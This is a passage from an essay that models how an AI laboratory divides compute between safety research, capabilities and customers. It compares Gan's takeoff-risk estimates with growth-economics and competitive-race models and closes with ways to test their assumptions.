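| Knowledge loses half its value by the end | 87.4% | 77.1% |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% |

In the spillover variant, each safety chip also advances capabilities a fifth as much as a capabilities chip does, the rate the AI Futures Project also assumes. At a 5% share, the risk stays at 75% because Gan defines the variant so that the reference schedule does not change. At 14.5%, capabilities research runs about 2% faster, which cancels less than a twentieth of the benefit of the extra safety work. If a fifth is a fair guess, this supports the view that safety researchers don't need to worry much about slightly advancing capabilities.

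Spillover matters more to a regulator who limits how much customers can lose. Better models arrive sooner, so customers lose less, and the regulator could move more chips to safety research without exceeding the limit. Gan calculates that a regulator who knew about the spillover in advance could lower the risk by another 5.4 percentage points.

The last row is the most discouraging. Nearly tripling the safety share lowers the risk by 24 percentage points when learning depends on the amount of compute, but by only about one point when research is a quarter as productive. Measuring the safety budget or the safety share would not distinguish the two cases.

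### Early work and borrowed time

Safety knowledge gained early reduces risk from then on. Giving safety research a large share of compute early also takes few chips from customers, since a third of 100,000 chips is fewer than 5% of 800,000. The best schedule Gan found therefore starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and cuts the share in steps to 5% by the halfway point in capability, around month 15. This schedule lowers the risk to 51.0%, compared with 57.7% for a constant safety share of 14.8%, which takes the same amount of service from customers.

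A low share late in the period can be the right choice if this laboratory has already built up enough knowledge, but an outsider who watched only the share would think it was gradually abandoning safety.

The case for starting early is weaker if old results do not apply to new models, or if better models make safety researchers much more productive. Gan finds that it could be right to increase safety compute relative to customer compute only if safety productivity more than tripled over the takeoff period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

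The effect of an extra safety chip also depends on where it comes from. When safety research has a 14.8% share, taking the chip from capabilities research reduces the hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to grow. But if safety research were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, taking the chip from customers would reduce the hazard more, because slower progress would mainly leave people exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

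### Enough knowledge by a given date

A deadline also lets us define spending relative to need more precisely. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both that the hazard will stay below about 1% a month and that no stage of development will be delayed by more than a year. The one-year limit represents the threat of a rival catching up.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as hazardous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. If they used every chip for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or just over 17 months in total. The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no division of compute could meet both the hazard limit and the deadline. The productivity required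 is actually higher than 57%, because the laboratory also needs chips to develop the model.

The laboratory needs a stock of knowledge by a certain date here, and many different shares could produce it. For example, it could spend a year on safety before starting capabilities research. By then compute has quadrupled, so the laboratory can follow the original capabilities schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half. Such a policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe even at the lowest safety productivity that lets the laboratory keep both promises, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

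### Why richer societies may spend a larger share on safety

Growth economists consider the same choice over generations. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) models a society that divides its researchers between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. As people get richer, the value of life can rise faster than consumption, in which case a larger share of research should go to safety.

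For example, suppose that doubling people's consumption cuts the value of their last dollar to a quarter. Staying alive is worth about as much to them as before, so they will pay about four times as many dollars for the same reduction in risk. Their income has only doubled, so the share they would give up also doubles. A society that keeps its safety share constant as it grows may therefore be spending too little on safety, even though it spends more every year. In an extreme case that Jones describes in NBER Reporter (2013), research is like Russian roulette, with a small chance of disaster in return for higher consumption. A sufficiently rich society may then do best to stop research altogether.

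*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020) applies the idea to catastrophes that could destroy humanity. In its model, scientists work either on consumption or on a stock of safety technology. Under moderate assumptions, risk first rises, because society can build dangerous technology before it is rich enough to spend much on safety, and later falls. But if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly, catastrophe may be impossible to avert.

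Faster growth can therefore reduce the total risk by bringing the safer period forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add that stopping technological growth is not safe if any dangerous technology already exists. If today's technology had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a society that stayed at this level for 1,000 years would have only about a 37% chance of surviving. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. But they study the speed of technology as a whole, whereas the laboratory in Gan's model can slow capabilities research while continuing safety research.

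The best safety share rises over time in the growth models but falls in Gan's. Gan traces the difference to three assumptions. First, apart from ordinary discounting, his model gives a lost unit of customer service the same weight at every date, so customers do not become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer. Second, the danger ends after the takeoff period, so there is less left to protect as time passes. Third, a given safety share produces no more learning when the laboratory has more chips. A rising share would be easier to justify if danger lasted for centuries and people valued extra consumption less as they grew richer.

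The growth models may not apply to AI at all. According to a *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner links risk to consumption, when the worst risks plausibly come from technology. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman argued that a country may pay for dangerous technology because it fears being conquered, however rich it is. The same could be true of a company that fears losing to a rival.

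### Races in which every firm wants more safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model that kind of fear with firms that split resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build AGI, and safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in disaster. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and disaster becomes more likely once AGI arrives.

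Safety falls short because a firm that slows down lowers its chance of winning but is still exposed to disasters its rivals cause. Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda, who co-developed the model, explains why in a UChicago Harris article (2026): "Because other firms are racing." A low safety share in such an industry doesn't show that the firms think safety research is useless, since they might all prefer a rule that made everyone spend more on it.

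A larger danger may not deter competitors either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, whoever caused it. The loss cancels out when each competitor compares deploying now with waiting, so its size doesn't affect when they deploy.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition to the takeoff model. Three racing laboratories get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they agreed on the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. Much of the difference comes from the prize for arriving first. Gan set the strength of that incentive at whatever level would make the laboratories put half of their compute into capabilities research, rather than measuring it.

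In the same model, requiring every laboratory to put 25% of its compute into safety lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%. If capabilities research is fixed at half of compute, the takeoff model's equations give a risk of about 46%. The laboratories probably respond to the extra safety by racing faster, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit. A minimum safety share therefore achieves less than it appears to if the rules don't also limit speed.

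The models differ on what one cautious firm can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down too if a firm makes a convincing commitment to safety. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and with other kinds of prize they may not slow down at all. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can lead firms either to rush to deploy first or to hold back and learn from their rivals' experience.

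### Data that could test the assumptions

Researchers could test whether learning depends on the share or the amount of compute by giving the same safety project different numbers of chips, then repeating the test on larger models. If more chips helped on a given model but the gain disappeared when the model grew in proportion to the chips, the share would be the better measure. Anthropic's experiments with AI safety researchers would be a convenient place to start, because a benchmark measures their progress. Showing that a better score meant less danger would be harder.

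In the growth models, people give up a larger share of their income for safety as they get richer. Economists could test this prediction using data on spending on health and safer products across countries and over time. AI laboratories are a poor test, since a company that devotes a larger share of its resources to safety as it grows may be responding to more dangerous AI models rather than to greater wealth.

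One could test the race models by comparing how laboratories divide their compute before and after a rival enters the market or commits to slowing down. The results would be hard to interpret because there are only a few frontier laboratories and many things change at once. The comparison would also require records that laboratories do not yet keep. In a stock market filing quoted by Gan, Anthropic says that it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its estimate that 6% of research compute went to safety relied on staff labelling the work as best they could.
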